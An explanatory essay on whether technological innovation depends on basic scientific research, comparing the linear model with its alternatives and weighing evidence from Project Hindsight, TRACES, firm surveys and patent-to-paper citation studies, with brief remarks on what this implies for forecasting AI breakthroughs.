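# The weak link between scientific research and technological innovation, and what it implies for forecasting sudden breakthroughs

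## What does it mean to say that science and technology are weakly linked?

The weak-link claim is that most technological progress depends little on basic science, or depends on it only slowly and indirectly, and that inventors owe more to earlier inventions, practical experience and trial and error. Many historians, economists and engineers hold this view. They think it is mostly wrong to describe technology as applied science, as people often do, with physicists and chemists discovering how nature works and engineers then turning the discoveries into products. For most of its history the claim has been part of an argument about public money, because governments that pay for science usually hope to get technology back. More recently, people who forecast artificial intelligence have taken it up and drawn opposite conclusions from it.

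### The terms

Basic research is done to understand something, with no particular use in mind. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) gives a clear example. In the 1960s, the chemist Osamu Shimomura, working at Princeton University, collected millions of jellyfish to learn why they glow green under ultraviolet light. Decades later, biologists were using the protein he isolated to tag and follow living cells, a use he had not been pursuing.

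Applied research is done to gain knowledge needed for a particular use. In another case that the National Research Council describes, a chemist at the glassmaker Corning accidentally heated a sheet of glass to 900°C instead of 600°C in 1953. When the glass fell on the floor, it bounced. Corning then set up a project to make stronger glass, and its researchers learned that a bath of hot salt would strengthen it, because larger potassium ions replace smaller sodium ions in the glass.

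An invention is a new device or method that works, and an innovation is an invention that someone has brought into practical use. The *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guide that governments follow when they collect innovation statistics, likewise counts a new idea as an innovation only when somebody uses it or makes it available to others. Corning had invented a tough glass called Chemcor by 1961, but at first it was barely an innovation. The company put it into some existing product lines, found no steady market and shelved it in 1971. Chemcor's return was delayed mainly by a lack of customers until 2007, when smartphone makers needed thin, strong glass and Corning brought it back in a reformulated version.

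Tinkering is improving a device or method by trial and error, without a theory that explains why it works. *An Overview of Innovation* (Kline and Rosenberg, 1986) gives the example of the firebox, the space in a boiler where the fuel burns. Combustion science could not predict how a new firebox would behave, so designers started from old ones that had worked, built a variant, tested it and tried again.

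The distinction between basic and applied research is the least reliable of these because it rests on motive. Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, quotes John Carty, an early twentieth-century vice-president of AT&T, who thought the two kinds of research "are conducted in exactly the same manner". If two chemists ran the same experiment, one to understand a reaction and the other to develop a product from it, a statistician would have to classify the first as basic research and the second as applied. Any count of how much technology owes to basic research therefore depends partly on how researchers' motives are classified.

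### The linear model

The linear model is the view that basic research leads to applied research, then to development (the work of turning knowledge into a finished product or process), then to products. Its most famous source is a report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's scientific research during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government should do for science in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, answered that it should pay for basic research, which he defined as work "performed without thought of practical ends". He said this research builds up scientific capital, the fund of knowledge that all practical applications draw on. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" because, he argued, new products rest on new principles, which come from pure science.

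Bush acknowledged that American mechanics had made great advances in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries, but he argued that times had changed and that a nation relying on others for its basic science would now fall behind in industry. The political scientist Donald Stokes was not convinced. He pointed out in *Completing the Bush Model* that the United States had made the greatest industrial strides in its history on borrowed science, and that Japan later did the same. This is a good objection to the idea that a country must do its own basic research to prosper, but a much weaker one to the idea that somebody must do it.

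The report's influence owed a lot to politics. Scientists wanted to keep their wartime funding without the wartime control, and Stokes thinks Bush's account of basic research served both aims. If research done with no thought of use turns into technology anyway, a government can pay scientists and leave them alone. Bush's plan for a single, largely self-governing agency failed. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, atomic, military and medical research had gone elsewhere. His account of basic research was more successful. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States raised spending on almost every branch of science instead of just building bigger rockets.

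Still, readers who go looking for the linear model in Bush's report will not find much of it. Godin found only a rudiment there, a one-way link from basic research to its applications, with no sequence of stages and no mechanism. In his account other people built the model, in three overlapping steps:

- Up to about 1945, scientists and industrialists argued that applied research grows out of pure research. Some already had longer sequences in mind. In 1928 Maurice Holland, who promoted industrial research at the US National Research Council, published a seven-step "research cycle" running from pure science to mass production, as a way of persuading firms to pay for laboratories.
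- Between 1934 and about 1960, industrial managers, business schools and government statisticians added development as a third stage. It was most of what company laboratories actually did.
- From the 1950s, economists and management scholars added production and diffusion, meaning the spread of a new product through the economy.

One of those economists, Rupert Maclaurin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been secretary of a committee that prepared material for Bush. *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017) shows that the committee's members and staff held different views of how science works. At the time, the president of Harvard championed the individual creative scholar, while the president of MIT had in mind something closer to a planned industrial laboratory.

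Critics have attacked the linear model since the 1960s, and Godin attributes its survival to statistics. Governments began to record and publish research spending under the headings basic, applied and development, in that order, while rival models had no statistics of their own. The OECD still uses the three headings, but its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) now states that the order does not imply that one activity leads to the next, and that development can inform basic research.

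Few people may ever have believed the linear model. The historian David Edgerton has argued that it hardly exists outside the writings of its critics. Godin answers that the name may be rare but the mechanism has been the standard explanation of innovation since the late 1940s, although he grants that few people, officials included, really believed in it. Similarly, Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, held that most knowledgeable people understood that the model fitted only rare cases, but that it took hold in political rhetoric anyway. Refuting a model that few people believed does little to establish the weak-link claim. A person can reject the linear sequence and still think that technology depends heavily on science, as those who proposed the best-known alternative did.

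### Two alternatives

Kline and Rosenberg called their alternative the chain-linked model, in which innovation begins with a design. An engineer sees a need or a possibility, sketches a device, and takes it through development, production and sale. Test results and customers' complaints lead engineers to return to earlier stages and revise the design. Science lies alongside the chain, and designers draw on it at whatever stage they get stuck.

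Engineers first draw on knowledge that already exists. Suppose an engineer wants a carburettor that mixes fuel and air almost molecule by molecule, so that a car uses less petrol. She considers whether she knows of a device that would do it, then asks her colleagues, searches the literature and consults specialists. Paying for new research, which is slower and costs more, makes sense only if none of these sources has an answer. Kline and Rosenberg based the example on a real case, in which an inventor had already developed and patented such a system before the science that would let engineers optimise it existed.

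The model has two further links. New research occasionally starts an innovation directly, as it did with semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering, and such innovations can create whole industries. Technology also contributes to science. Pasteur needed the microscope and Galileo the telescope, and Kline and Rosenberg thought it an open question whether science had depended more on technology or technology on science.

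"Weak link" is a slightly misleading label for this position, because the two authors thought engineers could hardly design any modern system without the accumulated knowledge of mechanics, thermodynamics and electromagnetism. They considered only the link to new research weak, and their model doesn't estimate how often designers exhaust existing knowledge. Godin complains that models with this many feedback loops look more like modern art than a usable framework. That is a little unkind, but almost any history of an invention would fit such a model.

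Stokes challenged a different part of Bush's picture, the assumption that understanding and usefulness are opposing aims of research. Louis Pasteur does not fit at any one point on a line from basic to applied research. He helped found microbiology while working on diseased silkworms, spoiled wine, anthrax and rabies. He pursued both aims fully, so he belongs at both ends of the line.

Stokes replaced the single line from basic to applied research with a two-by-two grid. It classifies research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. The physicist Niels Bohr sought to understand the structure of the atom without a practical use in mind, while Thomas Edison pursued commercial electric light without seeking fundamental understanding. Pasteur's work had both aims, and research like his falls in the box called "Pasteur's quadrant".

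A later example is Irving Langmuir, who studied the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric. No scientist had seen such surfaces before industry produced them. His work on their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company patents that protected its market for years. Cases like this led Stokes to picture science and technology as two loosely coupled paths. Each can advance for long periods without the other, and research in Pasteur's quadrant often links them.

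The weak-link claim is harder to test because research like Pasteur's can be classed as either basic or applied. Basic research looks extremely useful if his work is counted as basic, and much less useful if it is counted as applied. Official definitions do not resolve this, since the OECD has a category of "oriented basic research" that includes some work of this kind. Any study that traces inventions to their sources, such as the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight in the 1960s, has to classify such work, and the choice can change the result substantially.

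### Order, amount and cause

People who call the link weak may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

The claim about order is that devices usually come before the theory that explains them. The steam engine is the usual example, but Kline and Rosenberg preferred the bicycle. A century after its invention, an engineer who knew dynamics well tried to analyse the stability of a bicycle with its rider and failed.

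The claim about amount is that few inventions draw on recent basic research. Kline and Rosenberg argued that people do most innovation with what they already know. The claim is limited to recent research because much of what engineers know came from older basic research.

The causal claim is that more basic research would not soon yield more technology. Because it concerns what would happen if a government changed its spending, it is the most useful of the three claims to know and the hardest to establish. Godin thinks that new knowledge may be necessary for new technology, but that academic lobbies persuaded policy-makers to mistakenly treat it as sufficient.

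Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. At General Electric, the components came before the physics, which fits the claim about order, but fundamental research then brought large benefits, which counts against the claim about cause. With synthetic rubber, the science came first, and chemists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War. But according to Kline and Rosenberg, natural rubber was cheap, and synthetic rubber had little commercial future until the Second World War cut off natural supplies. More basic chemistry in the 1920s would probably not have improved its prospects.

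The claim about amount can also be true while the claim about cause is false. Suppose that 95 of every 100 inventions owed nothing to recent research, but the other five included the transistor and the laser. The claim about amount would be true, but a government that cut research because of it would be making a serious mistake. The word "soon" matters too. Bush wrote that industry "would eventually stagnate" without basic research, and a person could agree with him about the next fifty years while doubting that a bigger science budget would improve technology in the next five.

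The weak link matters to AI forecasters because they want to know whether AI capability could leap and whether anyone would see the leap coming. Some argue that if technology improves mostly by tinkering, progress is the sum of many small gains and leaps should be rare. Electric power fits this pattern. Kline and Rosenberg note that a kilowatt-hour took seven pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, and that most people could not name any of the improvements responsible. Others argue that if a working device needs no theory, a breakthrough needs no trail of scientific papers leading up to it and may come without warning. Both could be right, since leaps might be rare and also hard to foresee. But these arguments alone don't establish either conclusion. Small steps can come very quickly, and research did set off the great leaps that Kline and Rosenberg list,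 such as semiconductors, lasers and the atom bomb. If AI followed that pattern, forecasters would have some warning in the scientific literature.

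## What did studies that traced inventions back to their sources find?

One way to test whether inventions draw on recent basic research is to trace finished inventions back to their sources, finding out who had each idea and why they were doing the work. Two US government agencies paid for studies of this kind in the 1960s. The Department of Defense's investigators found hardly any basic research behind its weapons, but the National Science Foundation's investigators looked at five civilian innovations and concluded that most of the work behind them was basic research.

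### Two counts

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and its officials wanted to know what the money had bought. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams made up mostly of the department's own scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including ballistic missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

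Each team compared its system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and listed the science and technology that only the new one used. It then asked the design engineers where each item had come from, put the same question to the person they named, and so on until it reached whoever had started the work. The teams counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. A component might have one event behind it or a long chain of them. The teams documented 710 events. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, thought a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

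The teams counted an event as science if it was a theoretical or experimental study of natural phenomena. They counted it as technology if it produced a new material or manufacturing method, showed that an untried concept could do a particular job, or measured a material's behavior because a designer needed the information. By this classification, 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science.

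Isenson also looked at motive and found that only two of the 710 events, or 0.3%, came from undirected basic research, done mainly to extend knowledge. In nearly all the other scientific events, the researchers had a practical problem in mind, usually a military one.

Scientists mostly helped by explaining things that engineers were already using. For instance, noisy torpedo propellers prompted research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving liquid. Engineers then used the results to design quieter propellers. Isenson found only two cases in which recent science had shown engineers a fundamentally new way to reach a goal. One was the transistor and other solid-state devices, and the other was the thermal battery, which stays inert until heat melts the salts inside it.

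Old science mattered much more. Fewer than 16% of the technology events used science done after 1935, but many of the rest used nineteenth-century theory. Isenson wrote that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, these uses would have far outnumbered the recent events. He also found that people with PhDs were more than eight times as common among the contributors as in the comparable workforce. He thought undirected research had helped the department more by training scientists and engineers than by supplying ideas for weapons. The 0.3% figure leaves out both the older science and the training.

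The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund basic research, commissioned its own study from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES, examined the origins of the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

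The TRACES researchers looked much further back, in some cases to the 1850s. They classed about 70% of the events they found as non-mission research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge, without special regard for its application. The rest were development or research for a particular application. Their history of ferrites starts in 1895 with crystal chemistry. It then runs, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers put ferrites to their first commercial use.

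Non-mission research tended to come early, peaking 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Scientists had completed 30% of it by 30 years before, 70% by 20 years before and 85% by ten. Research for a particular application came later, with 38% complete by 20 years before and 62% by ten.

### Why the counts disagree

The usual explanation is the time window, the period in which an event must occur to count. Hindsight's teams generally went back only to 1945 for technology, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. The founding work in quantum mechanics, from the 1920s, was therefore too old to count, even though Isenson himself doubted that anyone ignorant of it could have invented the transistor.

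An invented example shows how much the window can matter. Suppose a company launches a gas detector in 2000 that depended on ten earlier events. Seven are basic studies of how certain crystals conduct electricity, published in 1931, 1938, 1946, 1952, 1959, 1967 and 1974. The other three are a 1984 applied study of how gases affect those crystals, a 1991 prototype and a 1997 manufacturing method.

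| How far back the count goes | Events counted | Basic research events | Share that is basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 70 years | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Every row describes the same detector, and the right window depends on the question. Going back 200 years would add Ohm and Faraday to the basic research, but it would also add generations of glassblowers and metalworkers to the other contributions. A 20-year window is reasonable for a minister who wants to know whether this year's grants will lead to products within 20 years, but a bad choice for anyone asking whether technology could develop without science.

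Still, the window can't explain the whole gap. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research, and a 20-year window would remove 49 of them and leave 21. Even if all 30 of the other events fell inside the window, non-mission research would make up 41% of the remaining 51. A ten-year window would still leave it with at least 26%, and both figures are far higher than 0.3%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what the older version lacked, so they left out any science that had gone into both. The Minuteman II missile, for example, needed some 50 technological advances over Minuteman I, but both relied on the same basic knowledge of how rockets and nuclear warheads work. Isenson acknowledged that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked very different,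 because a small number of events involving physicists such as Einstein and Fermi accounted for most of what was new about it.

The TRACES cases, by contrast, favor basic science. All five were wholly new when they appeared, and the researchers counted only work done up to that point, leaving out the years of engineering that usually follow a first version. Two of the five, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools that scientists use in their own research, so we would expect basic science to have contributed substantially to them. Neither study used a random sample of inventions, so neither percentage can be applied to technology in general.

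The two groups also counted different things. A Hindsight event had to include a test of whether an idea was feasible, which suits engineering better than theory. Hindsight always classified developing a new material as technology, but a TRACES researcher could call it non-mission research if the chemist had no product in mind. Hindsight also defined undirected research narrowly, as mainly small projects by one or two investigators that did not belong to a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. Research like Pasteur's would probably have counted as directed. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's.

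Both groups gave every event the same weight. Isenson defended this by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. The computer does need all of its parts, but some are much easier to replace than others. If one engineer had failed to make a small capacitor, another would probably have managed it soon afterwards, but it is much less clear that anyone would have found a substitute for the physics behind the transistor. We can therefore learn very little from a count of events about how long an invention would have been delayed without any one of them. Isenson himself noted that basic research had comparatively great value in the few cases where it contributed to a weapon.

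Both results suited the people who paid for them. Some critics thought the Department of Defense could cut its research budget and rely on work that other agencies supported. Hindsight's teams found that the department had directly funded 85% of the events, which made the budget much easier to defend. The National Science Foundation had an interest in showing that basic research is useful. When a draft of Hindsight's early results circulated in Washington in 1966, officials at the foundation objected to its statement that recent undirected research had contributed very little. The published version said that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

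Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, goes further and accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. The loose classification in TRACES and its choice of cases partly support this accusation. But Hindsight was less objective than Lane claims, because the department used its own staff to examine its own spending. The best reason to prefer Hindsight is that it had more cases and clearer rules, but these advantages only help with questions about weapons upgrades.

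The studies do agree about timing. Isenson found that directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon, and that undirected research could take 20 years or more. TRACES put the peak of non-mission research 20 to 30 years before an innovation. The two groups' sponsors wanted different answers, but both groups found that basic research usually reaches products slowly. This is fairly good evidence for the weaker form of the weak-link claim, that technology does depend on science, but slowly. Neither study helps much with the claim about cause, because both groups started from successes and never counted the research that led nowhere.

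### Clinical medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, American medical researchers, applied the tracing method to medicine. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart, lung and blood-vessel disease over roughly the previous three decades. The list included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of specialists, they went through thousands of papers and picked out 529 that they judged essential to these advances.

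Comroe and Dripps reported that about 62% of the key papers described basic research, and advocates of science funding have repeated the figure ever since. But they counted a study as basic if the investigator was looking for the mechanism behind an effect, even if the aim was to treat a disease. A doctor who studied how blood clots form in order to prevent strokes could therefore have been doing basic research. They also reported that 41% of the papers had no clinical orientation when they were written. That figure is the better one to compare with Hindsight and TRACES, because it depends on whether the researcher had a use in mind.

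Critics have mainly attacked the selection of papers. Comroe and Dripps already believed strongly in basic research, and their judgement helped to decide which papers were essential. Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in *From Bedside to Bench* (2003) and concluded that its method was not repeatable. They then used a different method to study advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, following the references in papers back through several generations, and found that only between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on how they measured it. This doesn't refute the original figure, because newborn care and heart surgery are different fields, but a result that can fall so far when the method changes is unreliable.

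### Asking firms

Tracing inventions is slow, so it covers few of them. Some economists have instead asked companies what research they used. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. He asked senior research executives what share of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the preceding 15 years.

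The average across the industries was 11% for products and 9% for processes. The industries differed widely:

| Industry | Firms in the sample | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 2% |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 2% |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% |

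The executives said recent academic research had given "very substantial aid" to a further 8% of products and 6% of processes. Firms could have developed these without the research, but the cost would often have made it unattractive to try. Counting these, recent academic research was important to about a fifth of new products. On average, the first sale came about seven years after the academic finding.

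These numbers are much higher than Hindsight's 0.3%, but they cover all academic research, not just basic research, and much of what firms use from universities is quite applied. *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return* (Webre 1993), a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes a later survey in which Mansfield asked 66 firms to name the academics who had contributed most to their new products. Most of the 321 researchers he then surveyed worked in applied fields such as engineering, computer science and chemistry. The share of products that depended on recent basic research was therefore probably well below 11%.

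Other features of the survey push the estimate down. The 15-year limit leaves out research that took longer to lead to an innovation, and Mansfield noted that some people in the drug industry considered the limit too short. He also surveyed only major firms. An earlier study of innovations between 1953 and 1973 found that firms with fewer than 100 employees made almost 60% of the innovations that came from academic research, but only about 20% of the others. A survey of large companies would miss many start-ups that academics founded to sell their own discoveries.

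Mansfield also estimated that society earned a return of 28% a year on its spending on academic research, and the first Bush administration cited the figure when it asked Congress for more money for basic research. Webre pointed out that this was an average over all academic research, so it didn't show what additional spending would return. Extra money might go to unknown researchers whose work industry was less likely to use.

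Mansfield (1998) repeated the exercise with 77 major firms for 1986 to 1994, in an update also titled *Academic research and industrial innovation*. The shares had risen somewhat, to about 15% of new products and 11% of new processes. The increase may be partly chance with samples of this size, but there was no sign that industry had come to depend less on universities.

Two larger surveys asked which industries use public research and how it reaches them. In the early 1980s, Richard Levin and colleagues at Yale University surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. Managers in 34 of these industries rated university research in computer science as highly relevant to their technology, and managers in 29 said the same of materials science. Managers in only four industries rated university physics that highly. Managers in far more industries considered physics relevant when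 asked about the science in general rather than current university research. This fits Hindsight's finding that engineers constantly used old physics but rarely used new physics.

Wesley Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 industrial laboratories in 1994. About a third reported that research from universities and government laboratories had recently suggested a new project, and a similar share had used it to complete an existing one. Customers and the firms' own factories were much more common sources of project ideas. The National Research Council notes that the two surveys agree closely. Academics seldom give firms prototypes to develop and sell, but their research shapes the methods that industrial laboratories use. Biomedicine is an exception, with closer ties between universities and industry, as Mansfield's figures for drugs suggest.

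Research managers usually know whether a project began with a customer's complaint or a journal article, and whether their staff read papers or talk to professors. They are much less able to say what would have happened without a piece of research. The executives in Mansfield's survey estimated that the products depending on recent academic work would have arrived at least nine years later on average without it, but nobody can observe when they would have arrived. Some firms gave Mansfield detailed data and others gave rough estimates. The figure for oil is based on answers from three companies.

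Managers may also overlook research that reached them indirectly. A chemist who learned a technique from a textbook or a new colleague may not know which laboratory developed it, and a firm that buys an instrument has little reason to trace the physics behind it. These omissions would make science look less important than it is. But executives whose company works closely with a university may overstate the university's contribution to justify the relationship. Memory was a problem for Hindsight too, since its teams relied partly on interviews about work that was sometimes 20 years old. Patent citations avoid this problem because applicants and examiners record them when the invention is new.

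## How closely do patented inventions build on published research?

An applicant for a US patent has to list the earlier work that bears on the invention, and the patent examiner may add to the list. Most entries are older patents, but some are scientific papers. Since papers also list their sources, a researcher can follow citations from a patent back through the scientific literature.

*The Dual Frontier* (2017), a very large study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, found that most patents and most papers are connected through citations. This is strong evidence against the view that science and technology are barely connected, but much weaker evidence that inventions need science, because a connection can depend on a single reference that a lawyer added to be safe.

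### Counting the steps

Patent-paper distance is the smallest number of citation steps between a patent and a scientific paper. Five invented documents show how it works:

| Document | What it cites | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 paper on the mathematics of branching cracks | None of the others | 2 |
| 1996 paper on why paint cracks | The 1988 paper | 1 |
| 2003 patent for a flexible paint | The 1996 paper | 1 |
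| 2009 patent for a painted bicycle frame | The 2003 patent | 2 |
| 2014 patent for a folding bicycle | The 2009 patent | 3 |

The count starts at the border between patents and papers. The paint patent cites the 1996 paper, so each has a distance of 1. The bicycle frame patent cites no papers, but it cites a patent that does, so it has a distance of 2. The folding bicycle patent has a distance of 3. No patent cites the 1988 paper, but the 1996 paper cites it, so the 1988 paper has a distance of 2.

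Distance is measured along the shortest path, so if the folding bicycle patent also cited the paint patent, its distance would fall from 3 to 2. A path can also depend on a single citation. If the paint company's lawyer had left out the 1996 paper, all five documents would be disconnected, though the paint would be the same. And even with a path connecting them, the folding bicycle may not use the mathematics of cracks at all, since its new feature is probably a hinge.

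### Most patents connect, but few directly

Ahmadpoor and Jones studied 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million papers published between 1945 and 2013. They could connect 60.5% of the patents to a paper. Among papers cited at least once, they could connect 79.7% to a patent. Jones had not expected the figure for papers to be so high (Madhusoodanan, 2017, *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*).

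About 21% of the connected patents, or roughly 13% of all patents, cited a paper directly. Later studies using other databases of papers found higher shares. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2024) puts the share at 20% for patents of publicly listed companies. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* (Arts and Melluso) puts it at 22% for all US patents since 1976, counting citations both on the front page and in the body of the patent. In all three studies, at least three-quarters of patents cite no paper.

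Indirect links between patents and research are easier to find than they sound, because the number of papers can grow quickly with each step back through the citations. If every paper cites 30 others, going three steps back from a single paper leads to as many as 27,000. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) began with 436,604 patents on inventions protected in the United States, Europe and Japan. Going back up to ten steps, it reached more than 31 million papers, about 72 for every patent. When several paths were equally short, it used one chosen at random. This is a sensible way to map citations, but the chosen path may not be the one the idea took.

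The delays between papers and patents are fairly short. When a patent cited a paper directly, the application came 6.66 years after the paper on average, and when they were six citation steps apart, the gap was about 20 years. Project Hindsight's estimates were similar. But these delays don't include the time from patent application to product, and the averages cover only cited papers, which are mostly recent.

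Madhusoodanan reports that universities and nonprofit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while the patents citing them belonged mostly to companies. So companies do at least look at public research.

### Close fields and distant ones

The distance between patents and scientific research varies greatly by field. Patents in artificial intelligence (AI) were among the closest, with a mean distance of under 1.5. Since the smallest possible distance is 1, more than half of the connected AI patents must have cited a paper directly. Patents in nanotechnology and biomaterials were also close, while patents for chairs and locks were among the farthest.

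Among scientific fields, mathematics was the farthest from patents, with a mean distance of 4.97. A theorem usually has to be applied in someone else's paper in physics, statistics or computer science before an inventor can use it, and each author tends to cite only the previous link in the chain. A large distance therefore doesn't make mathematics unimportant. The RSA encryption method, for example, depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century, which a search limited to papers published since 1945 can't find.

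A small distance can also be misleading, because a scientific paper need not report basic research or any theory. Engineers in machine learning often publish a paper to report that a new design scored better on a test, without being able to explain why. A patent that cites such a paper has a distance of 1, just like a patent that cites a study of how proteins fold. AI patents are close to publications, but patent-paper distance doesn't measure how much AI owes to theory.

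The weak-link claim is about basic research, but the surveys of industrial managers suggested that most of what companies take from universities is fairly applied. If the same is true of the papers that patents cite, the share of patents drawing directly on recent basic research must be smaller than the 13% to 22% that cite any paper.

### Are patents near science worth more?

A defender of basic research could reply that the number of patents citing science hardly matters if the important ones do. There is decent evidence that patents citing science are more likely to be important. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 7.62% of patents citing a paper directly were among the top 5% of patents by later citations, compared with 3.74% of disconnected patents.

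Ke, Teng and Min (2024), in *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*, found something similar in 3.7 million US patents from 1976 to 2009. They called a patent a hit if it was in the top 5% of its year and field for citations from other patents in its first ten years. Citing scientific papers doubled the odds of a hit. Citing recent papers helped more than citing old ones, as long as the papers varied in age.

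Papers that patents cited directly were also four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their own field. Jones takes this as a sign that researchers like Pasteur still exist. He may be right, but patents may also cite these papers because famous papers are easier for patent lawyers to find.

Citations from other patents measure a patent's influence on later inventors. Economists estimate its monetary value from how the company's share price moves when the patent is granted. Krieger and his co-authors used such estimates for 1.2 million patents granted between 1980 and 2010 to calculate the science premium, the extra value of patents that build directly on research. Depending on their assumptions, the premium was between 5.0% and 18.3% when they compared patents within the same company, and between 4.0% and 42.3% when they compared patents across companies.

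Patents further from science were also worth less. In one comparison across companies, patents that cited a paper were worth 36.9% more than patents four steps from science. The difference was 22.8% at two steps and 7.4% at three. This pattern suggests that citations to papers are more than a legal formality. However, companies that do a lot of science may simply be better at inventing, and these figures don't adjust for that.

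The underlying share-price estimates are rough. The US patent office issues patents once a week, and a large company may get dozens at once, so the method splits the change in the company's value equally among them. In 1994 IBM received two patents on the same day. One cited science and later received 35 citations from other patents, while the other cited no science and received three. The method valued each at $4.53 million. Of the patents that cited science, 82% were issued on a day when the same company also received patents that did not, so the equal split hides much of any real difference in value between the two groups.

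Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, found a deeper problem. The method starts from the equation

r = x + ε

where r is the movement in the share price around the grant, x is the part due to the patent, and ε is everything else that moved the price that week. Nobody can observe x, so the method estimates it by assuming that all of a company's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values. But someone who assumes this has already assumed that science makes no difference within a company. When Arora's team simulated data in which one type of patent was worth 10% more than the other, the standard method found almost no difference between them.

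They therefore let the two types have separate distributions and applied this method to 1.4 million patents granted to listed US companies between 1980 and 2019. The premium within companies was 14.27%, compared with 0.08% under the standard method.

That large change rests mostly on two numbers. The volatility of share prices, measured by the squared return, rose by about 2.27% around days when a company received at least one science-based patent, and by about 1.76% around days when it received only other patents. In this model, the average value of a patent is proportional to the square root of the rise. The square root of 2.27 ÷ 1.76 is about 1.14, which accounts for nearly the whole premium. However, days with at least one science-based patent are also likely to have more patents in total. The regression behind the two numbers adjusts for the company, the year and the weekday but not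 for the number of patents, so some of the 14% could come from that difference.

Science-based patents are probably worth more, but how much more is uncertain. Companies also protected their science-based inventions in more countries and were more likely to pay to keep the patents in force, and neither of these measures depends on share prices. Arora and his co-authors can't tell whether science produces better inventions or just patents that are easier to defend in court.

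Some of the premium may come from the inventors rather than the papers they build on. *Not like the others* (2025) examined biomedical inventors who had recently published in the top general journals of their field. Their patents drew more citations and were worth more to their companies than those of inventors who had never published. They also did better than the patents of inventors who had published, but not recently in those journals. This fits Isenson's view that science helped the Department of Defense largely by training people, but it could also be that very able people tend to write both good papers and good patents.

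### What a citation can and can't show

Krieger and his co-authors describe two patents in the same technical class. Coca-Cola's 1997 patent, for a vending machine that cools its contents with a mist of water, is five steps from science. A patent from the medical supplier McKesson, for a motorized carousel that helps restock medical supplies, cites 15 scientific articles and so is only one step away. But those articles report that similar databases had improved the running of hospitals, and that monitoring systems help prevent dangerous combinations of drugs. It's hard to believe that anyone needed these findings to build the carousel, though they are good reasons to buy one.

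A citation shows only that a paper was relevant to the patent, which is all patent law requires. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) compared the texts of patents and papers across 15.9 million citations. In most cases, the cited paper was not among the 1,000 earlier papers most similar to the patent. The study suggests that this may be due to the duty of candor, a rule in the United States and Israel that applicants must disclose whatever they know to be relevant. Consistent with this, patents from Germany, France, Korea and several other places were more likely to cite similar papers. Ahmadpoor and Jones used only US patents, so their network probably has an unusually high share of loose connections.

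In surveys that Arts and Melluso bring together, inventors considered 50% to 70% of the papers cited in their patents unimportant to the invention. About half of the citations from one patent to another reflected no influence either, and academics said much the same of more than half the papers they cited. The longer a chain of citations is, the less likely it is that every link reflects real influence. Suppose that half of all citations do, and that each is independent of the others. Every link would then be real in one in eight chains of three citations, and in one in 32 chains of five, which is about the average length for mathematics. A single long chain is therefore very poor evidence that a theorem contributed to an invention, although other chains may connect the two.

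Counting citations can also understate how much patents rely on research, which is an equally serious error. Between 30% and 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research cited no papers.

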